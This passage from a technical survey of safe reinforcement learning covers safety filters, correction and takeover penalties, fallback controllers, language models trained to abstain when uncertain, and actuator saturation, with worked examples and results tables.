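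SAC and TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, and storing the executed action did not harm SAC's performance on the pendulum. The critic then learns the value of safe actions correctly. However, it is never trained on unsafe ones, so its estimate for a proposed action of 3 is extrapolated from safe actions and may be wrong.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four options with five algorithms and ten training runs each. On a simulated quadrotor, storing the proposal with a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest corrections. Its average reward was also higher than that of agents trained without a filter. Storing the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when it chose a random safe one, especially with PPO. They recommend the penalty wherever possible, though they warn that an agent might exploit it in other tasks. For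 example, an agent could avoid corrections by staying far from every limit and ignoring its task.

### Why an exact critic goes flat

Suppose that executing an action $a$ has a value of $10 - (a-0.5)^2$, with the safe limit still at 1. The best action is 0.5, which is inside the limit. The filter corrects proposals of 1.5 and 3 to 1, so both earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, an effect called action aliasing. An exact critic gives every proposal above 1 the same value, 9.75, so its slope there is zero. If an actor follows the critic's slope, as in DDPG or TD3, and proposes 3, it will keep doing so, although it would gain 0.25 by moving to 0.5.

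A correction penalty restores the slope. With a weight of 0.5, the values are:

| Proposal | Executed action | Value without penalty | Slope | Value with penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 9.75 | 0 | 9.625 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.75 | 0 | 7.75 | −2 |

The negative slopes move the proposal down towards the limit. The penalty's slope shrinks to zero at the limit, so the penalty alone would move the proposal no further than 1. Just below 1, the slope of the task value moves the proposal towards 0.5. In practice the actor can cross the limit, because a neural critic smooths the kink between the two parts of the curve and exploration noise produces proposals on both sides of it.

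A constant penalty does not help an actor of this kind. A penalty of 0.5 per correction lowers the value of proposing either 1.5 or 3 to 9.25, so the critic is again flat. PPO and A2C can benefit from a constant penalty if some of their proposals are safe, because the penalty gives those proposals a higher advantage. But if the proposals have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one in 30,000 is safe.

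When an action has several components, the filter can make the critic flat in some of them but not others. Suppose two motors each have a limit of 1. The filter changes both (3, 0.2) and (1.5, 0.2) to (1, 0.2), so the critic is flat in the first component but still slopes in the second. If both components exceed 1, the filter changes every such proposal to (1, 1), and the critic is flat in all directions.

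Markgraf and colleagues prove the general version of this result for convex sets of safe actions and illustrate it with a quadrotor in a fixed state. After training a critic on random proposals, they let an actor follow the critic's slope for 50 updates. The actor's proposals never entered the safe set, and the filter would not have corrected the last one to the best safe action. They note that the problem may be milder with a less accurate critic, because its errors can leave some slope where an exact critic has none.

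Projection can also narrow the agent's later choices. Krasowski and colleagues found that an action at the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions for the next step, so a run of unsafe proposals quickly reduced the agent's options.

### A filter in the environment or in the policy

So far, the filter has been part of the environment. The agent proposes 3, and the critic learns what follows from proposing 3. A designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the actor's gradient runs back through the filter, $\Phi$:

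$$\nabla_\varphi J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{a_{\text{exec}}} Q(s,a_{\text{exec}})\; \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\; \nabla_\varphi \pi_\varphi(s)\big]$$

In the example, the critic's slope at the executed action 1 is −1, which correctly points towards 0.5. But the filter's output stays at 1 when the proposal moves from 3 to 2.9, so the middle factor is zero and the actor still receives no gradient. An inaccurate critic cannot help, because this factor depends only on the filter.

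Moving the filter from the environment into the policy changes neither the executed actions nor the rewards, so both designs have the same best achievable value. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs also learn identically from the same starting point when trained using A2C with generalised advantage estimation. The advantage depends only on rewards and state values, which are the same in both designs, and both update the actor using the probability of the action it originally proposed. Their proof does not cover PPO or SAC. For TD3, the designs can lead to different policies, because its critic also takes the action as an input.

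If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the task reward cannot repair the zero factor. The designer has to add a term that bypasses the filter. This can be a per-step loss on the distance between the proposal and the executed action, or a separate penalty critic that learns from the target

$$y_h = w\,\lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_h(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the next proposal before correction. Only the penalty critic gives both designs the same objective again.

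### Mixed results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested these options on their four simulated tasks, using both A2C and TD3 and weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The next table covers agents with the filter in the environment. Each cell gives the average number of corrections per test episode, followed by the return.

| Task | Algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
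| Pendulum | TD3 | 0, −12 | 0, −13 | 0, −29 | 0, −45 |
| Pendulum | A2C | 170, −177 | 1, −33 | 0, −25 | 39, −156 |
| Quadrotor | TD3 | 194, −49 | 170, −50 | 64, −44 | 46, −43 |
| Quadrotor | A2C | 200, −66 | 162, −50 | 98, −53 | 80, −52 |
| Obstacles | TD3 | 84, −34 | 86, −34 | 80, −33 | 97, −48 |
| Obstacles | A2C | 57, −19 | 66, −22 | 97, −41 | 100, −56 |
| Building | TD3 | 17, −16 | 3, −19 | 0, −20 | 0, −21 |
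| Building | A2C | 17, −14 | 13, −14 | 7, −14 | 2, −13 |

The penalty helped most where the filter had been correcting almost every action. On the quadrotor, it reduced corrections to TD3's actions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. A2C's return on the pendulum rose from −177 to −25 at a penalty weight of 0.5, but most of that gain disappeared at a weight of 2. TD3 needed almost no corrections on the pendulum even without a penalty, so adding one only lowered the return. On the building task, the penalty nearly eliminated corrections to TD3's actions but slightly lowered the return.

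On the obstacle task, larger penalty weights led to more corrections instead of fewer. The shortest safe path there runs close to the obstacles, and Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance. Squaring the penalty may also play a part, because small corrections are then penalized very little. Twenty corrections of 0.1 add up to a smaller penalty than one of 0.5. The counts do not show how large the corrections were, so they are not enough to tell whether squaring contributed.

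For TD3, the designs compare as follows, using the best weight for each kind of term:

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-step loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

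Putting the filter in the policy without an extra term was clearly worse on three tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With the better of the two extra terms, this approach matched or beat the reward penalty on every task in statistical tests. Choosing the best of four weights favors all the modified versions, since a designer with a single training budget might pick a worse weight.

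The version with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long to train. The extra time comes from calculating how the filter's output changes with its input, which is harder when the filter solves a more complex problem. The increase was smallest on the obstacle task, where the filter only checks whether an action lies in a given set. Adding a penalty to the reward did not measurably increase training time.

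### Separating the filter from the penalty

A filter and a correction penalty are usually used together, so either could cause a fall in violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated their effects in experiments with PPO and a Crazyflie drone. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with 50 control steps a second. The reward was at most 1 per step, for a maximum return of 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break a constraint. The filter looked 20 steps ahead and changed an action if it could not find a safe continuation.

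They tested every combination of three changes to training, with five training runs each:

- **Filtering** carries out the corrected action. It reduced violations during training to almost zero.
- **Penalising** subtracts the squared correction from the reward. It reduced violations, smoothed the motor commands and raised the return. It also works without filtering, in which case the filter calculates a correction but the drone carries out the original proposal.
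- **Safe resets** start an episode only in states from which the filter can find a safe flight. They sped up learning considerably and raised the return.

All three together gave the best return and the fewest violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then varied the correction weight in this combined version and compared it with ordinary training, in which a constant penalty for violations was the only safety measure:

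| Training | Penalty | Steps with violations in training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Ordinary | Violation, 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Ordinary | Violation, 1 | 74.5% | 199 | 207 |
| Combined | Correction, 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Combined | Correction, 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Combined | Correction, 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
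| Combined | Correction, 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

Raising the penalty weight a thousandfold hardly changed the share of violations in the combined version, so the filter accounts for most of the fall from 82.8% to 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the filter allowed slight breaches of its constraints so that it could always find a solution. The 82.8% for the ordinary agents is also unusually high, because those agents could start in states from which a violation was unavoidable and their episodes continued after a violation.

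The returns with the filter differ much less. The best combined version beat the best ordinary one by 2%, far less than the variation between flights. A larger correction weight mainly made the drone fly more smoothly. At a weight of 0.1, its motor commands changed about three times as fast as at a weight of 100, because the policy kept choosing actions beyond the limits, which the filter then corrected.

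The combined version, with filtering and safe resets, also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer simulated steps than ordinary training. But it took about five times as long per step, so the saving matters mainly when the steps themselves are slow or expensive, as on a real drone.

For the flights on a real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new agents in a more realistic simulator. The penalty's weight now appeared to affect violations during training, which fell from 11.9% of steps at a weight of 0.1 to 6.3% at 1 and 2.7% at 10. The results varied widely between runs. The weight may have mattered more because the filter's model was less accurate in this simulator, leaving more violations for the penalty to prevent. The filter accounted for most prediction errors but not the largest.

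In five real flights per setting, the combined version with a weight of 1 scored 316 out of a maximum return of 375. Ordinary training scored 264 without a penalty and 312 with a violation penalty of 1. A simple violation penalty therefore achieved most of the improvement in flight performance, although agents trained with it still broke constraints on 14.3% of training steps.

### Agents that depend on the filter

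The last column of the drone table shows the results of removing the filter after training. At a correction weight of 1, the return fell from 214 to 31. An agent that always proposes 3 and relies on the filter to change it to 1 performs well until the filter is removed and the machine carries out the 3. At a weight of 10, the average return was 211 with or without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 without it, so some flights went much worse. Every version violated constraints without the filter, though larger weights led to fewer violations.

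Hamilton and colleagues tested for this dependence by evaluating each trained agent with and without its filter. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock in two dimensions while a fallback controller enforced a speed limit that tightened near the target. The penalty was a constant 0.001 for each step on which the controller intervened. With PPO and an explicitly defined safe set, agents trained without the penalty still docked on 83% of attempts with the filter off, but they broke the speed limit on 155 steps per attempt. Agents trained with the penalty docked on 89% of attempts and broke the limit on about one step per attempt. An agent's dependence on the filter can therefore be visible only in its violations and not in its success rate.

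The penalty did not always work. When the filter instead simulated the fallback controller's future path to decide whether to intervene, these were the shares of successful dockings:

| Task | Penalty | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

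In two dimensions, the agents depended on the filter even with the penalty. Agents with identical settings also differed because of the random numbers used in training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries some risk of dependence. They left the effect of the penalty's size to later work, but the drone results suggest that the effect is large.

An agent may still need the filter even when its reward is well designed. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter from agents that choose both a control command and how long to hold it. Their reward already included a term for stability, but it could not replace the filter. Without the filter, agents could not hold their commands for as long and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode.

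### Learning from corrections without a penalty

A policy can also learn to avoid corrections without being penalized for them. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) train a second network to predict the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy's. If the policy outputs 3 and the filter subtracts 2, the network learns to subtract 2, so the next proposal is 1 and the filter has nothing to correct. The agent then explores around the action that the machine carries out, where different choices again have different outcomes.

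They tested this with TRPO and DDPG on a pendulum, using a filter whose model had the pendulum's mass and length wrong by 40%. The pendulum stayed within its limits throughout training, and by the end the filter no longer intervened in the test runs they show. In a second task, a car had to save fuel without hitting the cars in front of or behind it. The filter prevented every collision, whereas almost all trials without it had at least one. However, DDPG did not learn to drive efficiently with or without the filter.

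## Penalties and rewards tied to a fallback controller

A fallback controller may keep control for many steps, whereas a filter makes small corrections that leave the policy in control. During a takeover, the distance between the fallback's action and the policy's proposed action is a poor measure of the policy's mistake, because the fallback may brake as hard as it can even if a drone was only slightly too fast. Designers therefore often subtract a constant penalty from the reward, either once per takeover or for every step under the fallback.

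During a takeover, the agent may also get credit for rewards that the fallback earned, because the critic's target for the rejected proposal contains the reward and next state that the fallback produced. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) shows how much of the combined performance can come from the fallback. On a pendulum task, a poorly trained policy never reached the goal on its own and had an average return of −1,096. With a wrapper that could hand control to a fallback, the pair reached the goal every time and had a return of −372, close to the fallback's −373 alone. The fallback chose 99.5% of the actions. A better policy, which reached the goal on 77% of attempts by itself, raised the pair's return to −215, although the fallback still chose 88% of the actions.

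### Too small and too large a penalty

Suppose the drone's fallback can brake harder than the policy can. The drone can then enter a bend at a speed from which only the fallback can save it, and this earns 1 more in reward than slowing down in time. The fallback then takes over for 20 steps and earns 0.88 per step instead of the policy's usual 0.9, which reduces the total by 0.4. Ignoring discounting, the drone gains 0.6 each time it relies on the fallback, so it stops only if the penalty per takeover exceeds 0.6. If the fallback hovered instead and earned only 0.4 per step, each takeover would reduce the total by 10, and the drone would avoid takeovers without any penalty.

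A large penalty can make the agent avoid useful states. Suppose gusts of wind trigger a takeover on 2% of bends even when the drone flies carefully along the path. Staying well away from the path avoids these takeovers but earns 0.15 less reward per bend, after allowing for what the fallback loses. If the penalty is above 7.5, the expected penalty for following the path exceeds 0.15 per bend, so the drone stays away from it. The penalty therefore has to be between 0.6 and 7.5, and the designer rarely knows either limit in advance.

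The penalty has a lower limit only because the fallback can brake harder than the policy. If the policy could make the same moves without triggering a takeover, any positive penalty would be enough in theory, as with correction penalties.

### Docking with and without a takeover penalty

Hamilton and colleagues saw both problems in their spacecraft docking task. The next table shows averages for PPO agents in the two-dimensional version, tested with the fallback on and with an explicitly defined speed limit.

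| Training | Steps per attempt | Steps under the fallback | Docked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no penalty | 451 | 269 | 60% |
| No fallback, violation penalty | 763 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Fallback, no penalty | 349 | 242 | 85% |
| Fallback, takeover penalty | 710 | 1.1 | 88% |

Agents trained with the fallback controller but without a penalty left 69% of the flight to it. They approached too fast, relied on the fallback to slow them down, and finished in half the time the penalised agents needed.

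The takeover penalty may not explain all of the change. At 0.001 per step, it adds up to only 0.24 over 242 steps, while docking earns 1. The reward for penalised agents also included a penalty at least 100 times larger, 0.1 or more, for each step above the speed limit. The unpenalised agents had an average test return of −22.5, about what 242 speeding penalties would produce after adding the rewards for approaching and docking. The speeding penalty therefore seems to have applied during takeovers as well.

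SAC agents learned to avoid takeovers without learning to dock. The penalty reduced the time under the fallback from 148 to 25 steps per attempt, but the docking rate with the fallback on fell from 3.8% to 0.1%, and almost every attempt ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The penalty was probably not the main cause of the failure to dock, because SAC rarely docked in any version of this task. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the reward values suited PPO better.

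Hamilton and colleagues also compared this fallback, which stepped in at the last moment, with a filter that made minimal corrections. PPO agents achieved their first successful dockings earlier with the filter, but they reached high returns with less training when they used the fallback. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the agents' greater freedom to explore before the fallback takes over. Across all their experiments, an ordinary violation penalty without a fallback produced good agents most consistently, followed by a penalty for fallback takeovers. The fallback is still necessary if the agent must not break constraints during training.

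### Ending the episode at a takeover

In the docking task, the agent keeps collecting rewards after a takeover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces an algorithm called SAILR that removes these rewards.

SAILR first needs a rule for takeovers. Let $\mu$ be the fallback policy, and let $Q_c(s,a)$ be the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes the action $a$ and the fallback controls every later step. The fallback takes over if

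$$Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\mu) > \eta$$

The left side is an advantage computed from risks instead of rewards. Suppose the threshold $\eta$ is 0.03. If the proposed action has a risk of 6% and the fallback's own action a risk of 1%, the difference is 0.05 and the fallback takes over. If the drone is already in so much danger that the two risks are 91% and 90%, the difference is only 0.01 and the policy keeps control. A rule that capped the risk at 5% would switch to the fallback in both cases, although in the second this would lower the risk by only one percentage point.

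Training then repeats four steps:

1. The learning algorithm supplies its current policy, and the machine runs it under the takeover rule.
2. When a proposal triggers a takeover, the fallback brings the machine to safety. The program leaves these steps out of the policy's training data.
3. The program stores the rejected proposal with a reward of −1 and marks the episode as finished.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO trains on the stored data. The designer can also use new data to improve the estimate of $Q_c$.

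The policy thus learns a surrogate task with no separate safety constraint, in which a takeover gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Every state offers at least one action that does not trigger a takeover, because the lowest-risk action cannot be riskier than the fallback's. Since task rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always chooses such actions has a return of at least 0 from any state, while an action that triggers a takeover has a return of −1. The best policies in the surrogate task therefore never cause a takeover.

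This argument can fail if the fallback has options that the policy lacks, such as cutting the power. Some states may then leave the policy no permitted action. If the agent can earn 1 per step for ten steps on the way to such a state, it may accept the −1 penalty at the end. Wagener and colleagues show that in such cases the best policy can still trigger takeovers, however large the finite penalty is.

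### What SAILR guarantees

A trained policy $\hat\pi$ usually falls short of the best return in the surrogate task by some amount $\varepsilon$. Wagener and colleagues prove two limits on how it performs without the fallback. For a general takeover penalty $p$, which is 1 in SAILR, their results give

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \Big(p + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,P^* + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{risk}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \text{risk}(\mu) + \frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

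- $\pi^*$ is the policy to compare with, for instance the best policy that meets the safety constraint.
- $P^*$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would have triggered a takeover, with early steps weighted more heavily.
- $\text{risk}(\mu)$ is the estimated risk of the fallback from the start of an episode.
- $\sigma$ allows for estimates of $Q_c$ that are too optimistic.

The first limit is on lost performance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy has a 1% probability of triggering a takeover, the trained policy loses at most about $1 + \varepsilon$. If that probability is 50%, the loss can reach 50.5. A fallback that takes over too readily can therefore keep the agent from learning good behaviour, even if the learning algorithm works perfectly.

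The second limit keeps the policy almost as safe as the fallback, but only if the errors are very small. At the same discount factor, a threshold of $\eta = 0.01$ adds 1 to the limit on the risk, which makes the limit useless because no probability can exceed 1. For $\eta$ and $\sigma$ to add no more than one percentage point, together they must not exceed 0.0001. If the penalty is 1, a policy whose return is 1 unit below the best possible return also makes the limit useless. With a penalty of 100, the same shortfall adds only one percentage point, but the factor in the first limit rises from 101 to 200. In practice, a larger penalty may also be harder to learn and so increase $\varepsilon$.

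### Results with two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two tasks. In the first, a robot earned rewards for following a circle at high speed but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle. The fallback slowed the robot down. The researchers estimated the risk with a trained network, an accurate model of the robot, or a biased model.

Over ten training runs per method, all three versions earned higher returns, were safer after training and had fewer violations during training than three constrained methods. These were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces the cost limit at every update; a Lagrangian version of PPO; and a variant of the Lagrangian method that also filtered out actions its cost critic rated unsafe. In both tasks, the risk estimates also included closeness to the unsafe region as a cost, to make takeovers more cautious.

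In the second task, a half-cheetah had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods, and its final policies performed about as well as CPO's.

One of the takeover rules for the half-cheetah was based only on the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when run without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the guarantee did not apply because this rule rejected every available action in some states. Rules that accounted for several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe after training.

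### A fallback for home batteries

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) combined corrections, a fallback and a penalty in four test houses. Each house had solar panels, a home battery and equipment that imitated household consumption and an electric car. Every 15 minutes, a TD3 agent set the power for the home battery and the car charger. Its reward was the negative of the electricity cost in euros, with 1 subtracted if the action it originally proposed would have broken a constraint, such as the limit on power from the grid.

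A safety layer checked the proposed settings every 5 seconds and changed unsafe ones to the nearest safe setting. If a proposed setting was too far from any safe one, a fallback controller took over, which stored surplus solar power in the home battery and used it when the house needed it. The safety layer then calculated how much power was left for the car.

The experiment rotated four control methods through the houses and produced 48 comparable days for each method. The learning agents had trained on three months of data from a simple rule-based controller and spent only 12 days in each house. Electricity cost 25.5% more under the agents than under the other methods. The agents exceeded the grid limit by a total of 593.9 watt-hours, compared with 408.4 for the rule-based controller and 27.1 for a decision tree.

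A penalty of 1 euro was large for this task, where 15 minutes of electricity cost about 4 cents on average, but the agents' discount factor was only 0.7. A penalty one hour ahead therefore counted for 24% of its size, and one five hours ahead for less than 0.1%. As training went on, the agents often emptied the home battery early in the test day. Near the end of the day, the battery had to recharge under the experiment's rules, sometimes while the car was charging, and the safety layer had to intervene. The resulting penalty came too long after the early discharge to discourage it.

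The penalty also depended on the safety layer's model, which contained errors. For example, some of the batteries delivered less power at low charge than the model assumed, so the layer sometimes failed to act when a house drew too much from the grid. The agent then received no penalty, because the model had predicted no violation. Ruddick and colleagues did not test other penalties, so the effect of this one remains unknown.

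Some designers add the fallback only after training, so the agent cannot learn from takeovers. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a controller for a power network that hands control to an optimisation program when its critic's uncertainty about the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The designer sets this threshold so that the fallback covers a chosen share of critical states in a test set.

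### Letting the agent choose the fallback

In the methods described so far, a separate rule decides when to call the fallback. If the agent makes this decision itself, its reward has to set the penalty for calling the fallback. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to make only this decision. An ordinary autopilot steered a simulated six-rotor drone through a permitted box in random winds. At each step, the agent could let the autopilot continue or stop the rotors and open a parachute, which ended the mission.

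The agent received 0 for staying in the box, −1 for leaving it and $-\alpha$ for opening the parachute. If the parachute always prevented an exit and the agent had only one chance to open it, the best policy would open it whenever the probability of leaving without it exceeded $\alpha$.

In the first experiments, the agent opened the parachute in every episode, partly because of random exploration. If an agent chooses at random on 1% of steps and half of those choices open the parachute, it has a 92% chance of opening it within 500 steps. The agent then rarely completes a mission and cannot learn the value of continuing. Lowering the rate of random choices did not solve the problem, because the critic's random starting values could also favor the parachute.

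Lazarus and colleagues therefore first trained the critic on flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the box. After further training, the agent balanced unnecessary deployments against exits from the box better than the rule did at any distance they tested. The test covered one short mission, in which about a quarter of flights left the box without a parachute.

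### Language models that can give up

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, which can fall back by admitting they do not know an answer. Success earns 1, the fallback earns $c$ and an error earns 0. These are the parachute rewards with 1 added to each, so $c$ corresponds to $1-\alpha$. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$, so an ideal agent falls back whenever $p$ is below $c$.

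The difficulty is that $p$ changes during training. Arora and colleagues first trained a small neural network to find its way through mazes on a 15 by 15 grid. It could reach the goal within 50 steps, take an easy passage to a safe square, or fail by hitting a wall or running out of time. With an ordinary policy gradient and a fixed fallback reward, the results were:

| Fallback reward $c$ | Result |
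|---|---|
| 0.1 | The network stopped using the fallback and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It still solved some mazes, but soon stopped improving and mostly fell back |
| 0.3 and above | It always fell back and solved no mazes |

The network's initial success rate was close to 0.2. With $c = 0.3$, falling back was the better choice for the untrained network, even though more training would have made attempts worthwhile. Once the network always fell back, it had no new attempts to learn from.

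In the methods in this study, the model attempts the same task many times, and each reward is compared with the group's average. If every attempt ends in the fallback, every reward is $c$, all differences are zero and the model learns nothing. These methods do not use a learned critic, so a slow or inaccurate critic cannot explain this collapse.

### Why the gradient vanishes

The problem begins before the model falls back every time. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error, so the expected reward is $p_S + c\,p_F$. Consider a simple policy that has one adjustable score for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the score for success is

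$$p_S\,\big(1 - p_S - c\,p_F\big)$$

If success is rare, this slope is small no matter how valuable success is. For language models, Arora and colleagues prove more generally that as one outcome's probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the total probability of the others.

They replace the expected reward with a weighted sum of two logarithms:

$$(1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

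The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether through success or the fallback. The slope of $\log p_S$ is the slope of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$, which cancels the small factor. With $c = 0.4$ and equal probabilities of success and error, the slopes for the simple policy are:

| Fallback | Success | Slope of expected reward | Slope of new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
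| 98% | 1% | 0.0060 | 0.594 |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.599 |

In training, the program estimates this objective by dividing a total weight of $1-c$ among the successful attempts in a group, so two successes among 64 attempts share the same total weight as 20 would. If no attempt succeeds, only the second term has an effect, and the model learns to prefer the fallback to errors. Groups must therefore be large enough to contain some successes. In the maze task with $c = 0.8$, training with 16 or 32 attempts per group still produced a network that always fell back, while training with 64 did not.

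The new objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a model succeeds with a fixed probability $p$ whenever it attempts a problem and can choose only how often to try. If $p$ is above $c$, always trying is best under both objectives. If $p$ is below $c$, never trying maximizes the expected reward, but the new objective is highest when the model tries on a share $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of occasions. With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, for example, it tries 40% of the time and is wrong 20% of the time. These extra attempts give the model a chance to improve but lead to errors that an ideal agent would avoid.

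### Results in mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems using five values of $c$. A sentence added to each problem indicated how cautious the model should be. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), errors fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting ($c = 0$) to 8.9% at the most cautious ($c = 0.8$), while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

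The least cautious model solved 20.9% of the problems when it answered every question. The cautious model solved 17.8% and declined to answer 73.3%, so about two thirds of its answers were correct. An ideal agent with $c = 0.8$ would answer only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right, so the cautious model still answered somewhat too often.

In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model with $c = 0.4$ learned to decline every training problem under the ordinary policy gradient. With the new objective, it solved 21% of them and declined 58%.

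The fallback reward can also help the model complete the task. In Minesweeper, the model uncovers squares one at a time and fails if it hits a mine. Avoiding mines without finishing the board counts as the fallback. A model trained with $c = 0$ finished 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With $c = 0.5$, it finished 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines led the model to safer positions from which it could finish more easily. The ordinary policy gradient, also trained with $c = 0.5$, again produced a model that always fell back.

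## Action saturation

Even without a safety filter or a fallback controller, a machine cannot always carry out the policy's command, because every actuator has a maximum force, speed or angle. The underwater vehicle in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* has eight thrusters of up to 40 newtons each. The force of thruster $i$ follows from its command $u_i$:

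$$f_i = \text{clip}(u_i, -1, 1) \times 40\ \text{N}$$

Clipping replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit, so commands of 1, 1.5 and 3 all produce 40 newtons. Action saturation occurs when the policy's output is at or beyond the actuator's limit.

"Saturation" can also refer to the policy network. Many actors pass their raw output $z$ through the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and so keeps the command within the limit. The tanh curve is almost flat when $z$ is far from zero, and a network whose raw output lies on this flat part is also called saturated. If the designer scales the network's largest command to half of what the actuator can deliver, the network can saturate while the actuator still has half its capacity left.

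### Reserve, direction and switching

An actuator at its limit cannot increase its output to counter a disturbance. For example, a thruster with a 40-newton limit that uses 30 newtons to hold a vehicle against a current can add another 10 if the current strengthens. Once the thruster reaches 40 newtons, any further increase in the current makes the vehicle drift.

Clipping can also change the direction of the combined force. Suppose two thrusters at right angles, each limited to a force of 1, receive commands of 2 and 1. Clipping reduces these to 1 and 1, so the combined force points 45 degrees away from the first thruster instead of 27. The classical controllers in the underwater study avoid this by scaling all eight forces by the same factor, which in this example would give 1 and 0.5.

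A saturated policy can switch abruptly between extremes. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, simulated an air vehicle whose controller learned during flight to follow a changing angle of attack. One actor commanded a pitch rate, and a second actor converted it into a control-surface deflection of up to 20 degrees. In the baseline version, an error of about 0.1 degrees drove the first actor to its limit, so the command jumped from one extreme to the other when a small error changed sign. The deflection changed by 0.28 degrees per step on average, over a hundred times as much as in the smoother versions. Such switching wears out the actuator and can make the vehicle oscillate.

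### Why a squashed actor stops learning

In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, the critic's slope reaches the raw output only through the slope of tanh. With $a = \tanh z$,

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 z\big)$$

Suppose the critic correctly estimates that a gentler command would be better, with a constant slope of −1, and each update adjusts $z$ directly with a step size of 0.1:

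| Raw output $z$ | Command | Slope of tanh | Updates until $z$ falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.07 | 65 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 510 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 27,500 |

In Li and van Kampen's baseline, one actor's raw outputs lay between 7.5 and 10 and the other's between 5 and 7.5, where the slope of the squashing function is well below 0.001. They attribute this to large learning rates and the lack of a smoothness term, and they describe saturation as irreversible because the gradient has vanished by then.

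Saturation also reduces exploration. In *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that noise added before tanh loses its effect when the raw output $z$ is large. Noise of ±0.5 moves the command between −0.46 and 0.46 if $z$ is 0, but only over a range of about 0.0002 if $z$ is 5. They clip the raw output before applying tanh, which worked slightly better than clipping without tanh. Their algorithm estimates gradients from random changes to the actions and does not differentiate through the clip. In DDPG, the same clip would completely block the gradient for any raw output outside its limits.

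### Windup in PPO

PPO does not use the critic's slope, so the flat parts of tanh do not directly shrink its gradient. *A Unified Dynamics Framework* prefers tanh to clipping because clipping would set the policy gradient to zero beyond the limit, but this argument applies to actors that follow the critic's slope. Neither function enters PPO's gradient as long as PPO computes its probabilities from the raw sample, before tanh or clipping, as it does in that study. PPO's problem is instead that all samples beyond the limit have the same effect on the machine.

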